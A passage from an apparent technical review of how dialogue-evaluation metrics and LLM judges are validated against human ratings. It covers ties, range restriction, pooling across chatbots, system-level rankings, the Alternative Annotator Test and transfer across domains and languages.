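| 20% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

This limit has nothing to do with noisy raters. It would apply even if everyone agreed on every reply.

For more than two levels, the limit is √(1 − Σpᵢ³), where the pᵢ are the shares of replies at each level. If 80% of replies get the top rating, 15% the middle one and 5% the lowest, the limit is 0.70. With three equally common levels it is 0.94, so a coarse scale lowers the limit only slightly if raters spread their ratings evenly across it.

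Tied human ratings explain almost none of the low correlations for interest on PersonaChat, but they would explain a good deal of a low correlation for understandability. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) list a tie ratio for each of the USR ratings, apparently the share of reply pairs with the same average rating. On PersonaChat it is 0.24 for the Interesting ratings (which they label "Engaging"), 0.31 for Maintains Context and 0.84 for whether the reply was understandable. With these ratios, the highest Spearman coefficient that a metric with no tied scores could reach is 0.94 to 0.97 for interest, 0.91 to 0.95 for context and only 0.48 to 0.54 for understandability.

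Ties in the metric's own scores also matter. When Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score each text once from 1 to 5, it gave equal scores to 45% of pairs. Averaging ten scores per text cut that to 18%, and the typical correlation with human ratings among outputs from the same system rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

Ties can also cause a calculation error. The short formula with Σd² gives a coefficient of 0.5 to a metric that scores every reply the same, even though such a metric can't rank anything. Standard software avoids this by applying Pearson's formula to the ranks, with tied replies sharing a rank.

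### Range restriction

A metric's correlation with human judgements falls when the replies are more alike in quality, even if the metric's errors stay the same size. If a metric's score is the reply's quality plus random error, r/√(1 − r²) is the spread in scores due to quality divided by the spread due to error. A correlation of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Halving the spread in quality halves this ratio to 0.375, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.35.

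| Correlation on the full range | Spread falls to three quarters | Spread halves | Spread falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The table applies to Pearson's coefficient and is a good approximation for Spearman's. It understates the fall in correlation because it treats the human ratings as exact, whereas the raters' noise stays the same size as the spread narrows. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.7 on the full range, halving the spread would lower that reliability to 0.37, and the correlation of 0.6 would fall to 0.28 instead of 0.35.

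This effect should matter most in datasets of strong chatbots, whose replies have few obvious faults. The figures Yeh and colleagues report partly fit that explanation. USL-H's correlation with overall quality was 0.699 on the PredictiveEngage replies but 0.189 on FED's single replies. Between the same two datasets, the correlation fell from 0.640 to 0.117 for USR and from 0.622 to 0.118 for GRADE.

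By the same arithmetic, if narrowing were the only cause of these falls, the spread in quality would have to shrink a lot, to about 20% of its former size for USL-H, 14% for USR and 15% for GRADE. Narrowing should also lower every metric's correlation, but DynaEval's rose from 0.160 to 0.323. FED's conversations are also much longer (about 12 utterances of context instead of one), and DynaEval was built to follow the links between utterances. Range restriction is probably only part of the reason for the low values on FED.

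Adding terrible replies to a test set would raise nearly every metric's correlation without making the test fairer. The test replies should cover the same range of quality as the replies the metric will be used to score, which is narrow when a developer is comparing two versions of a good chatbot. Published correlations would be easier to interpret if researchers printed the standard deviation of the human ratings beside them.

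### Ranking replies and ranking chatbots

On DSTC6, BERTScore agrees with human ratings best on single replies and poorly on whole systems, while GRADE does the reverse. Yeh and colleagues' figures for these and four other metrics show how much the measured agreement depends on whether single replies or whole systems are compared, and on which correlation coefficient is used.

| Metric | Spearman, replies | Spearman, systems | Pearson, systems |
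|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.337 | 0.265 | 0.671 |
| METEOR | 0.323 | 0.084 | 0.633 |
| Deep AM-FM | 0.295 | 0.674 | 0.817 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.217 | 0.093 | 0.825 |
| DEB | 0.214 | 0.492 | -0.261 |
| GRADE | 0.122 | 0.611 | 0.784 |

BERT-RUBER has the highest Pearson correlation in the table but almost no Spearman correlation with the ranking of the systems. One or two systems far from the rest would produce this result, as the single terrible reply did in the five-reply example. DEB's Pearson and Spearman correlations have opposite signs.

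The system-level figures are also uncertain. The organisers count 19 systems, which gives a 95% interval of about -0.23 to 0.65 for BERTScore and 0.20 to 0.84 for GRADE. These intervals overlap, so BERTScore's lead on replies is much more certain than GRADE's lead on systems.

Smaller collections can't support a system-level ranking. On GRADE's DailyDialog data, which have only two systems, 9 metrics get a system-level Spearman correlation of 1 and 13 get -1. The nine include ADEM, whose correlation with ratings of single replies was 0.07, and the thirteen include GRADE, whose developers collected the data. Yeh and colleagues call the two-system results much less informative, but their tables print these correlations without the asterisk that marks non-significant results, probably because the software returned a p-value of zero for any perfect correlation.

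With four systems, a random ranking matches the human order one time in 24 on average. The highest value of Spearman's coefficient below 1 is 0.8, which occurs when one pair of neighbours is swapped. A proper two-sided test of a perfect order gives p = 0.08. A perfect order can be significant only with five or more systems (p = 0.02 for five), and Wei recommends at least that many.

USR-PersonaChat has four systems, and 6 of the 23 metrics (QuestEval, RUBER, DEB, GRADE, USR and Deep AM-FM) have a system-level Spearman correlation of 1.000 there. If all 23 metrics ranked the systems at random, about one would get a perfect score. But as on Topical-Chat, one of the "systems" is evidently the new human-written replies, which should be easy to rank first. A metric that ranked those first and the three chatbots at random would get a perfect score one time in six. Among 23 such metrics, about four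 would get perfect scores on average, and six or more would do so about 17% of the time.

A perfect correlation for systems also doesn't show that a metric is the best. RUBER has a correlation of 1.000 for systems but only 0.190 for single replies, while USL-H has the highest correlation for single replies (0.523) but 0.8 for systems. On GRADE's ConvAI2 data, which also have four systems, DynaEval ranks the systems in the exact reverse of the human order.

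### Pooling replies from several chatbots

Researchers usually calculate a reply-level correlation over all the replies in a dataset together, whichever chatbot wrote them. Differences between the chatbots can then create a correlation that doesn't exist within any single chatbot's replies, or hide one that does.

| Chatbot | Human rating | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
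| Strong | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Strong | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weak | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weak | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Weak | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Metric X has a correlation of 0.54 over all six replies and -1 within each chatbot. It ranks the better chatbot's replies above the weaker one's, but it reverses the order of each chatbot's own replies. Metric Y has a correlation of -0.54 over all six replies and 1 within each chatbot. It would be ideal for choosing the best of several candidate replies from one chatbot, but it scores the weaker chatbot higher, much as the DSTC12 judges overrated Mistral.

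Gao and colleagues give names to four ways of grouping the scores:

- Global: one correlation over all outputs from all systems.
- Input: a separate correlation for each conversation across the systems' replies to it, then the average.
- Item: a separate correlation for each system across its own replies, then the average.
- System: one correlation between the systems' average scores.

In their figures, averaged over 30 sets of ratings of summaries, translations, stories, descriptions of data and dialogue, BERTScore is a real example of metric X. It has a system correlation of 0.60, a global correlation of 0.22 and an item correlation of -0.02. Its global correlation evidently comes from differences between systems, because its scores don't separate good outputs from bad ones within a single system. GPT-4 Turbo, scoring from 0 to 100 with ten answers averaged, has correlations of 0.93, 0.58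 and 0.39, so its scores separate both systems and the outputs of a single system, though they separate systems much better.

Pooling scores can hide agreement between judges when one judge's generosity varies from group to group. In Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' study, the raw scores of Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini had a Spearman correlation of only 0.15 across combinations of model, task and personality. A constant difference in generosity would not have lowered the correlation, but GPT-5-mini gave generous scores mainly to calm, organised assistants, especially with stable, conscientious or introverted customers. When the researchers calculated how much each of the ten personality types gained from an assistant that knew the personality, the two judges' gains correlated at 0.92. Subtracting one condition from another cancels a preference that affects both equally.

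The grouping should match how the metric will be used. Item correlation suits filtering one chatbot's replies, input correlation suits choosing among several chatbots' replies to one message, and system correlation suits choosing a chatbot. A global correlation mixes all three. Many papers don't state which grouping they use.

### Pearson, Kendall and pairwise accuracy

Pearson's coefficient reflects the size of the gaps between scores, but extreme values can dominate it. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, repeat a warning from work on machine translation that a few very good or very bad systems can inflate it arbitrarily. Even without an obvious outlier, a metric with a high Pearson correlation can put many pairs of systems in the wrong order. In a 2017 contest, BLEU's Pearson correlation with human ratings of 11 German-to-English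 translation systems was 0.923, but its Kendall coefficient was 0.564, which means that it ordered 12 of the 55 pairs wrongly.

Kendall's coefficient is easier to interpret than Spearman's because it counts the pairs of items that the metric and people rank in the same or opposite order, but ties lower it more. Gao and colleagues also found that it barely changed when a judge gave finer scores, although finer scores should make a coarse judge agree better with people.

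Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the right order. Wei and Jia prefer it for comparing systems because developers have to decide which of two systems is better. On 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BERTScore's ranking differed from the human ranking 10.2% of the time and BLEU's 14.1%, while a simulated fresh sample of human ratings differed from the original one 6.5% of the time. For summaries, the error was 29.6% for ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, and 6.7% for human ratings.

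Pairwise accuracy is a poor test of a metric when the two systems are nearly equal, because the human verdict is then close to random and any disagreement with it counts as the metric's error. Average human ratings are unbiased but vary much more from sample to sample than metric scores, which are biased. Wei and Jia conclude that for translation a metric can be right more often than a small group of raters, especially if the quality difference is small. They describe a contest in which human raters and most metrics disagreed about two systems, and a second round of human ratings agreed with those metrics.

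### Counting only clear differences

One way to avoid the coin-toss problem is to leave out pairs of systems with similar human ratings. King and Flanigan (2026) did this in *Dialogue-SWEBench* when they checked their judge of coding assistants. They combined four models with three agent designs to make 12 systems and rated 30 conversations from each. They then used a statistical test to pick out the pairs of systems whose human ratings clearly differed. Rank accuracy is the share of these pairs that the judge put in the right order.

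For naturalness, the judge was right on all 42 such pairs. For coherence, it was right on 43 of 51 (84.3%), even though the kappa on single conversations was only 0.51. This is partly because averaging 30 conversations removes much of the judge's random error.

The choice of pairs also raises the reported accuracy. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, and the coherence figure leaves out the 15 hardest. If the judge did no better than guessing on those, its accuracy over all 66 would be about 77%. Each system also appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, so one system that the judge misplaced badly could account for most of the eight errors. Rank accuracy shows whether a judge will notice a clear difference between systems, but not whether it will notice the small difference made by a developer's latest change.

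### Agreement when people see no difference

When raters compare two conversations directly, they can also answer that neither is better. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues showed crowd workers 175 pairs of booking conversations and asked which assistant would have satisfied the customer more. Two workers judged each pair, and 22% of their answers were "About the same". Gemma 4 called a tie in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%.

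The judges agreed with the workers' answers 59.0% of the time on average, and 76.3% of the time when ties were excluded. If people call ties in 22% of answers, a judge that never calls a tie can match at most 78% of them. Since 59.0 is 76% of 78, ties account for nearly the whole difference. Two workers agreed with each other less often than the judges agreed with the workers, 47.4% of the time with ties and 65.1% without.

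Including ties penalizes the judge for choosing a winner that may be slightly better. Leaving them out hides that the judge picks a winner in almost every pair, including those in which people see no difference, and kappa doesn't correct for this. A developer who uses such a judge to compare two equally good assistants will often get a result that favours one of them. Spearman correlations between graded scores have a similar weakness, because a metric gets credit for scoring equally good replies alike only if the scores are exactly the same.

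### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

No correlation comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the coefficient with a yes-or-no question: does the LLM represent a group of raters at least as well as one of its members does? Their test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and it has five steps:

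1. Leave one rater out and compare both that rater and the LLM with the remaining raters on every item. For ratings on a short scale, the comparison counts exact matches.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the LLM. A draw counts for both.
3. Subtract a small allowance ε from the rater's share, because people cost more, and test whether the LLM's share is significantly larger than what is left.
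4. Repeat for every rater and correct for the number of tests.
5. Accept the LLM if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose three people rate a reply 2, 4 and 4, and the LLM rates it 4. If the first person is left out, the LLM matches both of the others and the first person matches neither, so the LLM does better. If either of the others is left out, the LLM and that person do equally well.

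Suppose that over 100 replies the LLM does at least as well as one rater on 70, and the rater does at least as well as the LLM on 75. The LLM is 5 percentage points behind, which is within the 10 points that ε = 0.1 allows, but p is about 0.25, so it fails against this rater. With 1,000 replies and the same rates, p would be about 0.02. A sample of 100 is enough only for an LLM that is clearly as good as the raters.

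On nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed with at least one of four prompting methods. They also propose comparing judges by the average advantage probability, which is the average of the shares in step 2 over all raters. It is the chance that the LLM does as well as a randomly chosen person, which is easier to explain to a manager than a Spearman correlation of 0.4.

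The test requires the same people to rate every item, but *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of the 20 datasets it examined don't meet that condition. The paper's version draws several ratings of each item at random, replaces one with the LLM's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, so if agreement among humans is 0.40, agreement with the LLM included may drop to 0.34. Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, LLMs passed 35% of the time with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each judge. The second figure is probably optimistic because it comes from picking the best of several results.

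Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that raters share little judgement for an LLM to preserve. Agreement on engagingness is sometimes lower than this, as it was among Finch and colleagues' students who only read the conversations. Scores from older metrics such as FED can't match a rating of 4 out of 5, so a developer would first have to convert them to the raters' scale.

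According to Mehri and colleagues, participants in the 2021 workshop on dialogue evaluation suggested comparing metrics with the effect of the conversation instead of with ratings. For a tutoring chatbot, that effect could be how much students' test results improve after they use it. Casual conversation has no such test, which is why researchers ask people for ratings.

### How twelve correlation measures compare

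The workshop participants also suspected that correlating metrics with average ratings could lead to wrong conclusions about which metric is better, but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown this. Gao and colleagues provided part of the evidence. They combined the four groupings with the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients to get twelve measures, which they applied to 32 metrics on their 30 sets of ratings. Any two measures ranked the metrics differently, and changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient.

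They then compared the measures on discriminative power and ranking consistency. To test discriminative power, they took each of the 496 pairs of metrics, randomly swapped the two metrics' scores a thousand times, and counted how often the swapped scores gave a gap in correlation at least as large as the real one. That proportion is the pair's p-value, and a lower average across all pairs is better. To test ranking consistency, they split the data in half, ranked the 32 metrics on each half, and correlated the two rankings. A higher correlation is better.

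| Grouping | Average p-value, Pearson | Average p-value, Spearman | Consistency, Pearson | Consistency, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| Input | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.768 | 0.738 |
| Item | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.653 | 0.643 |
| System | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.698 | 0.485 |

Global Pearson came first on both tests, and global Spearman was a close second. Kendall's coefficient usually did slightly worse than Spearman's. System-level Spearman did badly, as expected, because it often has only five or six systems to rank.

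The dialogue data are an extreme case because they include so few systems. For the Interesting ratings on Topical-Chat, the consistency of system-level Spearman was 0.132, so the two halves of the data produced nearly unrelated rankings of the metrics. On PersonaChat it was 0.889, the best of the twelve measures, but the average p-value was 0.374. With so few systems, the coefficient can take only a few values, and it may stay the same across halves without separating good metrics from bad ones.

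Gao and colleagues' tests measure how stable a correlation is, but a stable correlation can still be wrong. A global correlation uses the most data points, so it should be stable, but the extra stability may come from differences between systems. Metric X in the pooling example would get a similar positive value every time. Their results are a good reason to distrust system-level rankings from a few chatbots, but only weak support for preferring global correlation for every purpose.

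### The case for keeping Spearman

Most of the problems above would remain with a different coefficient. Range restriction, pooling and the choice of level also affect Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients, and Pearson's also fails to detect a metric that always scores too high. The main weakness that comes from using ranks is that they discard the size of the gaps between scores. This seems to matter little for single replies, since global Spearman and global Pearson performed almost identically in Gao and colleagues' tests.

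Spearman's coefficient ignores the size of the differences between scores, but as a result it doesn't depend on each metric's scale and is less affected by lopsided scores. BLEU-4, for example, scores most chatbot replies at or near zero and a few much higher. On DSTC6, BLEU-4's correlation with human ratings of single replies was 0.131 by Pearson's coefficient and 0.298 by Spearman's, so Pearson's coefficient alone would understate how well BLEU-4 orders the replies.

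Spearman's coefficient is therefore a reasonable default for ranking single replies, if researchers also report the correlation within each chatbot, the spread of the ratings and the share of ties. It is a poor default for ranking fewer than about ten chatbots, because a list of the human and metric averages takes up little more space and shows which chatbots the metric misplaced.

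## Testing whether a metric works in other domains

Developers usually want to use a metric on conversations that nobody has rated. A correlation measured on one dataset helps them only if it holds in another domain (a different kind of conversation), and often it doesn't. For example, GRADE's Spearman correlation with human ratings is 0.571 on the ConvAI2 replies that its developers collected but 0.122 on DSTC6.

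Two datasets can differ in topic and setting, language, the length of the conversation before the reply, the chatbots that wrote the replies and the question raters were asked. Several of these usually change at once. GRADE's ConvAI2 replies and the DSTC6 replies are both in English and follow short openings, but they differ in topic, chatbots and the question raters were asked. The fall from 0.571 to 0.122 therefore can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

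### The same metrics on nine datasets

The table gives turn-level Spearman correlations from the 2021 assessment by Yeh and colleagues. They rank the first four metrics as the best for judging single replies. DEB is a BERT model pretrained on Reddit conversations and then trained on DailyDialog++, a set of good, random and deliberately misleading replies to everyday conversations.

| Rated replies | GRADE | USR | USL-H | DEB | HolisticEval | Average of the first four |
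|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticEval | 0.697 | 0.645 | 0.537 | 0.663 | 0.764 | 0.64 |
| PredictiveEngage | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.699 | 0.580 | 0.365 | 0.64 |
| GRADE, ConvAI2 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.457 | 0.504 | -0.010 | 0.51 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.352 | 0.418 | 0.523 | 0.373 | 0.113 | 0.42 |
| GRADE, EmpatheticDialogues | 0.297 | 0.255 | 0.235 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.30 |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.217 | 0.423 | 0.340 | 0.116 | -0.123 | 0.27 |
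| GRADE, DailyDialog | 0.253 | 0.057 | 0.093 | 0.363 | 0.020 | 0.19 |
| DSTC6 | 0.122 | 0.166 | 0.179 | 0.214 | -0.004 | 0.17 |
| FED | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.189 | 0.187 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | |

The four leading metrics' average correlations across the nine datasets differ by only 0.02, while the datasets' average correlations across those four metrics differ by 0.48. Knowing the dataset therefore helps far more than knowing the metric when guessing a correlation in this table.

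HolisticEval's correlation of 0.764 on its own data is for its coherence score alone. On other datasets, Yeh and colleagues averaged its scores for coherence, fluency and self-consistency, so part of the drop comes from using a different score.

Three rows come from DailyDialog conversations, so they share a language and a general topic, but the four metrics average 0.64 on two of them and 0.19 on the third. The most obvious difference is the chatbots. Early Seq2Seq models wrote the replies in the first two sets (PredictiveEngage also includes human replies), while a Transformer generator and a ranker produced those in the third. Weak chatbots alone don't guarantee high correlations, though, because most of the DSTC6 systems were also early Seq2Seq models.

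A metric's correlation with human judgements can also depend on how the chatbot produces its replies. On GRADE's data, USR's correlation was 0.415 for replies picked from a list and 0.149 for replies the chatbot wrote itself. Mehri and Eskenazi had warned of the opposite problem, that USR might not work well for chatbots that pick their replies.

Yeh and colleagues also grouped replies by the length of the conversation before them. Correlations fell with length for most of the metrics built on BERT-style models, rose for three built on GPT-2 (HolisticEval, FED and DialogRPT) and barely changed for USL-H, DEB and Predictive Engagement. But almost all the long conversations come from a few datasets, such as FED and DSTC9, so some of this effect may be due to the chatbots in those datasets rather than to length.

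### Training data, design or tuning

Yeh and colleagues conclude that most metrics perform best on the datasets their developers first tested them on. They suggest that the developers may have trained a metric on similar conversations, designed it around features of their data, or tuned its settings to that data.

The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that metrics do better on data their developers collected. GRADE, USR and FED all have their highest turn-level correlation on the HolisticEval data, which none of their developers collected. The advantage is clearer when the metrics are ranked on each dataset. GRADE comes first on its ConvAI2 replies, USR on Topical-Chat, and HolisticEval on its own data. But GRADE ranks below DEB on its other two datasets, and USR ranks below USL-H on PersonaChat.

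Training data alone can't explain why a metric does better on one dataset than another. Huang and colleagues trained GRADE on DailyDialog, but its correlation with human judgements is much lower on their DailyDialog replies (0.253) than on their ConvAI2 replies (0.571). USL-H was also trained on DailyDialog, yet it has the highest correlation of any metric on PersonaChat.

Retraining a metric on new data is a better test because the metric's design stays the same. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) retrained USR, USL-H and GRADE on four kinds of conversation at once in *MDD-Eval*. Across six test sets, USL-H's average correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.369, but GRADE's fell from 0.394 to 0.379 and USR's from 0.358 to 0.317. USR's correlation on PersonaChat replies fell from 0.571 to 0.174, although the new training data included that kind of conversation.

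In a second, more successful experiment, *PoE* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) retrained parts of the same three metrics on data from five sources, using DEB to label the examples and dropping the doubtful ones. GRADE's average on Topical-Chat rose from 0.192 to 0.314, and USL-H's from 0.163 to 0.312. Training on matching conversations therefore seems to help if the examples of good and bad replies are also reliable, though this experiment changed both at once.

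A metric's design probably affects its correlation with human judgements less than the dataset does. In its developers' own tests, GRADE's topic graph added about 0.03 to the average correlation, compared with a gap of 0.45 between ConvAI2 and DSTC6.

Tuning is the hardest to check, but newer ratings provide some evidence. *PoE* includes results on 4,829 rated PersonaChat replies from DSTC10, a 2022 contest. GRADE's developers couldn't have tuned for these replies, and its correlation on them is 0.415, compared with 0.571 on the older ConvAI2 replies. The tested part of USL-H falls by a similar amount, from 0.563 to 0.398, although its developers didn't help produce the ConvAI2 ratings. The newer set includes replies from GPT-3 and BlenderBot, a strong open chatbot, so the change in replies is a more likely cause of both drops than tuning.

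### Three ways to test transfer

In a zero-shot transfer test, developers train a metric on some kinds of conversation and test it on another without further training. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021), in *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue*, trained a simple model on conversations from Twitter and an Ubuntu help forum to predict relevance from features a person can check, such as the share of a reply's content words that have a synonym earlier in the conversation. They tested it on HUMOD, a set of rated film dialogue. Its training data had no film dialogue or human ratings, so it couldn't have memorised either.

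HUMOD tests metrics on film dialogue, which changes the topic but not the task. Its raters judged the real next line of each conversation and a line picked at random, and most trained metrics learn by telling real replies from random ones. *PoE* reports correlations of 0.565 for GRADE and 0.644 for USL-H on HUMOD, much higher than on replies from good chatbots.

A more systematic test leaves out one domain at a time. With five kinds of conversation, a developer trains the metric five times, each time on four of them, and tests it on the fifth. Each domain serves as the test once, so the developer can't choose only a favorable one. Comparing each version with a sixth, trained on all five, shows how much the left-out domain's own data adds. The test replies, raters and question are the same for both versions, so any difference must come from the training data.

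The third design uses separate in-domain and out-of-domain test sets, and *PoE* uses 11 of the first and five of the second. This design needs only one training run, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. The PoE metric averages 0.502 on the in-domain sets and 0.429 on the out-of-domain sets, which looks like a moderate loss from leaving its training domains.

GRADE was trained only on DailyDialog. Eight of the 11 in-domain sets come from other sources, so they are as unfamiliar to GRADE as the five out-of-domain sets. Yet GRADE averages 0.376 on the eight and 0.296 on the five. That gap of 0.08 is as large as PoE's, so the five sets are probably harder, and PoE's loss may have little to do with its training domains.

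### Metrics built to transfer

MDD-Eval uses self-training, in which one model labels the training data for another. Zhang and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. They trained a teacher model on DailyDialog++ to sort replies into relevant, misleading and random.
2. They created new replies to conversations from DailyDialog, ConvAI2, EmpatheticDialogues and Topical-Chat. Some came from chatbots, and others were real replies that they had translated into German and back, scrambled or partly rewritten. The teacher labelled every reply, and they discarded those on which it was less than 70% confident.
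3. They trained a student model on 600,000 of the labelled examples. It also had to fill in hidden words, which exposes it to each domain's vocabulary, and to give similar answers when a reply changed slightly.

The average correlation over six test sets was 0.371 for the teacher, 0.442 for a student trained only on the labels and 0.476 for the full student. The full student improved most on Topical-Chat, which was in its training data, from 0.218 to 0.520. Its training data did not include films or Twitter. Its correlation on films rose from 0.383 to 0.537, still well below DEB's 0.649, and on Twitter it fell from 0.249 to 0.227.

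PoE (Panel of Experts) replaces the single student with a shared model and five small add-on networks called adapters. Each adapter trains on one kind of conversation, while the shared model trains on all of them. PoE uses the matching adapter's score for the kinds of conversation it was trained on, and averages all five adapters' scores for any other kind. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 2 million examples from the four sources above and Reddit, using DEB to label them.

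| Out-of-domain set | GRADE | DEB | One model, same data | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED (single replies) | 0.148 | 0.181 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| HUMOD | 0.565 | 0.649 | 0.655 | 0.674 |
| ESL | 0.300 | 0.422 | 0.402 | 0.464 |
| NCME | 0.219 | 0.286 | 0.262 | 0.285 |
| ConTurE | 0.249 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.354 |
| Average | 0.296 | 0.368 | 0.403 | 0.429 |

The fourth column shows results for an ordinary model that the researchers trained on the same data, which helps separate the effect of the adapters from the effect of the data. The adapters add 0.026 on average.

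Some of PoE's training sources are also used in these tests. The researchers used only the training and validation parts of each source, so PoE was not trained on the test conversations. But the chatbots DialoGPT and BlenderBot wrote many of the "appropriate" training replies, and one or both of them also wrote replies in ESL, NCME and ConTurE. PoE may therefore give higher scores to replies in their style.

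A further experiment has a more serious data leak. The researchers fine-tuned a version of PoE on a small share of the human ratings from each test set. With 40% of the ratings, half for training and half for deciding when to stop, the average correlation over the 16 sets rose from 0.481 to 0.602. However, they measured this correlation on the whole of each test set, including the replies used in fine-tuning. Some of the gain may come from the model memorising those ratings, and a fair test would use only the other 60%.

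Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023) returned to reference replies in *RADE*, but used them differently from BLEU. Their metric takes in the conversation, a reference and the chatbot's reply together and predicts a score for both replies, so a reply can beat the reference without sharing any words with it. They pretrained the metric on 54,438 examples with human ratings from several sources, then trained it further on three new collections of their own. The table gives Spearman correlations on those collections.

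| Metric | Twitter customer service | EmpatheticDialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.434 | 0.568 | -0.005 |
| RADE, pretrained only | 0.491 | 0.601 | 0.390 |
| RADE, trained further | 0.569 | 0.849 | 0.465 |

The pretrained RADE's performance varies much less across domains than GRADE's, which Shi and colleagues credit to the reference and the varied training data. But 33,795 of the pretraining examples came from DSTC6, the source of the customer-service conversations, and 900 came from PersonaChat. Only EmpatheticDialogues was new to the pretrained RADE, and both metrics did best on it.

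The 0.849 figure is not evidence that the metric works in other domains, because the training and test data came from the same annotators and the same four chatbots. The annotators also scored each reply against a reference whose score they could see. RADE has an advantage over GRADE because it takes that reference as input too.

Many new domains have no reference replies. For FED, Shi and colleagues either retrieved a substitute from other conversations, which gave a correlation of 0.368, or had GPT-3 write one, which gave 0.347. PoE scores 0.367 on FED's replies without any reference.

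### Other languages and other wordings

*xDial-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) changes the language but keeps the topics, chatbots and rating questions the same. It uses a commercial service to translate 18 English datasets, with 14,930 rated replies and 8,691 rated conversations, into nine languages, and reuses the English ratings.

Their main results are Pearson correlations, so they aren't comparable with the Spearman figures above. For single replies, ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) averaged 0.471 in English, 0.433 in Chinese, 0.365 in Korean and 0.346 in Hindi. Alpaca, a small model trained mainly in English, fell from 0.337 in English to 0.131 in Hindi. A multilingual version of PoE trained only on English examples averaged 0.439 over the ten languages, slightly more than the 0.431 of a version trained on all ten. Training examples in each language seem unnecessary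 with a multilingual base model.

The method assumes that a Hindi speaker would rate a translated reply as an English speaker rated the original. Poor translation can break this assumption. Bilingual speakers rated the translations from 4.75 out of 5 for Chinese to 4.17 for Hindi, and across the nine languages these ratings have a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with ChatGPT's results. Some of ChatGPT's apparent weakness in Hindi and Korean may therefore come from the translations, although these languages could be hard for both ChatGPT and the translation system.

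The eleventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11) tested metrics across languages and changes in wording. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its two tasks. In the first, entrants scored conversations in English, Chinese and Spanish. In the second, they scored English conversations whose sentences a program had paraphrased. People had rated the original wording, and a robust metric should agree with their ratings equally well after paraphrasing.

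Team 4, which combined several trained models with ChatGPT, won the language task for single replies with an average correlation of 0.488 (0.482 in English, 0.394 in Chinese and 0.589 in Spanish). The English and Chinese data differ in more than language. Most of the English replies came from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3, while most of the Chinese ones came from three Chinese chatbots and were scored by different raters. On paraphrased English replies the team reached 0.489, so paraphrasing seems not to have lowered its correlation.

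Results for whole conversations were less stable. Team 4's English correlation fell from 0.534 in the language task to 0.303 on the paraphrases, while the organisers' baseline rose from 0.241 to 0.480. Much of this could be chance, since one test had 99 conversations and the other had 59.

### Do LLM judges remove the problem?

An LLM judge isn't tied to everyday chat by a dialogue training set, as GRADE is, so it largely avoids one source of failure. In *xDial-Eval*, though, ChatGPT's average over all languages and reply datasets (0.424) was about the same as that of PoE (0.431), a much smaller multilingual model. Zhang and colleagues got the best result, 0.489, by averaging PoE's scores with those of LLaMA-2, an open language model that they had trained further on artificial dialogue examples. These models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current judges perform.

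Most of the 2026 judge studies described earlier cover a single kind of conversation, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the judge, the question or the spread of quality. In Meshkov's study, a partial exception, the same judge and procedure agreed with people much better on the faithfulness of news summaries than on whether a chatbot's reply fits the conversation. Changing the question can therefore make a judge less reliable. Changing the chatbots can also cause errors, as at DSTC12, where every metric overrated Mistral.

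A judge may also have an advantage on old benchmarks if its training data included the test items or their human ratings, a problem called contamination. USR, FED and GRADE's ratings were public by 2021, so later models could have trained on them. *xDial-Eval* provides only indirect evidence of this. Without extra training, Baichuan-2 and Falcon had average correlations of 0.126 and 0.102 on single replies, compared with 0.038 for LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues think the two models' pretraining text may have resembled the benchmark's conversations. That wouldn't prove that the models had seen the ratings, and correlations this low suggest that they gained little from them if they had.

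Paraphrasing the test conversations could show whether a judge model relies on memorised replies, since it should then do worse on the new wording. But the model might still recognise a conversation from its topic and order, which paraphrasing keeps. New conversations with new ratings are a stronger check, but they need new chatbots, and some judge models may favour replies from models similar to themselves. DSTC11's English conversations were new, but Team 4 used GPT-3.5 to judge replies that came partly from GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT.

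### What an average hides

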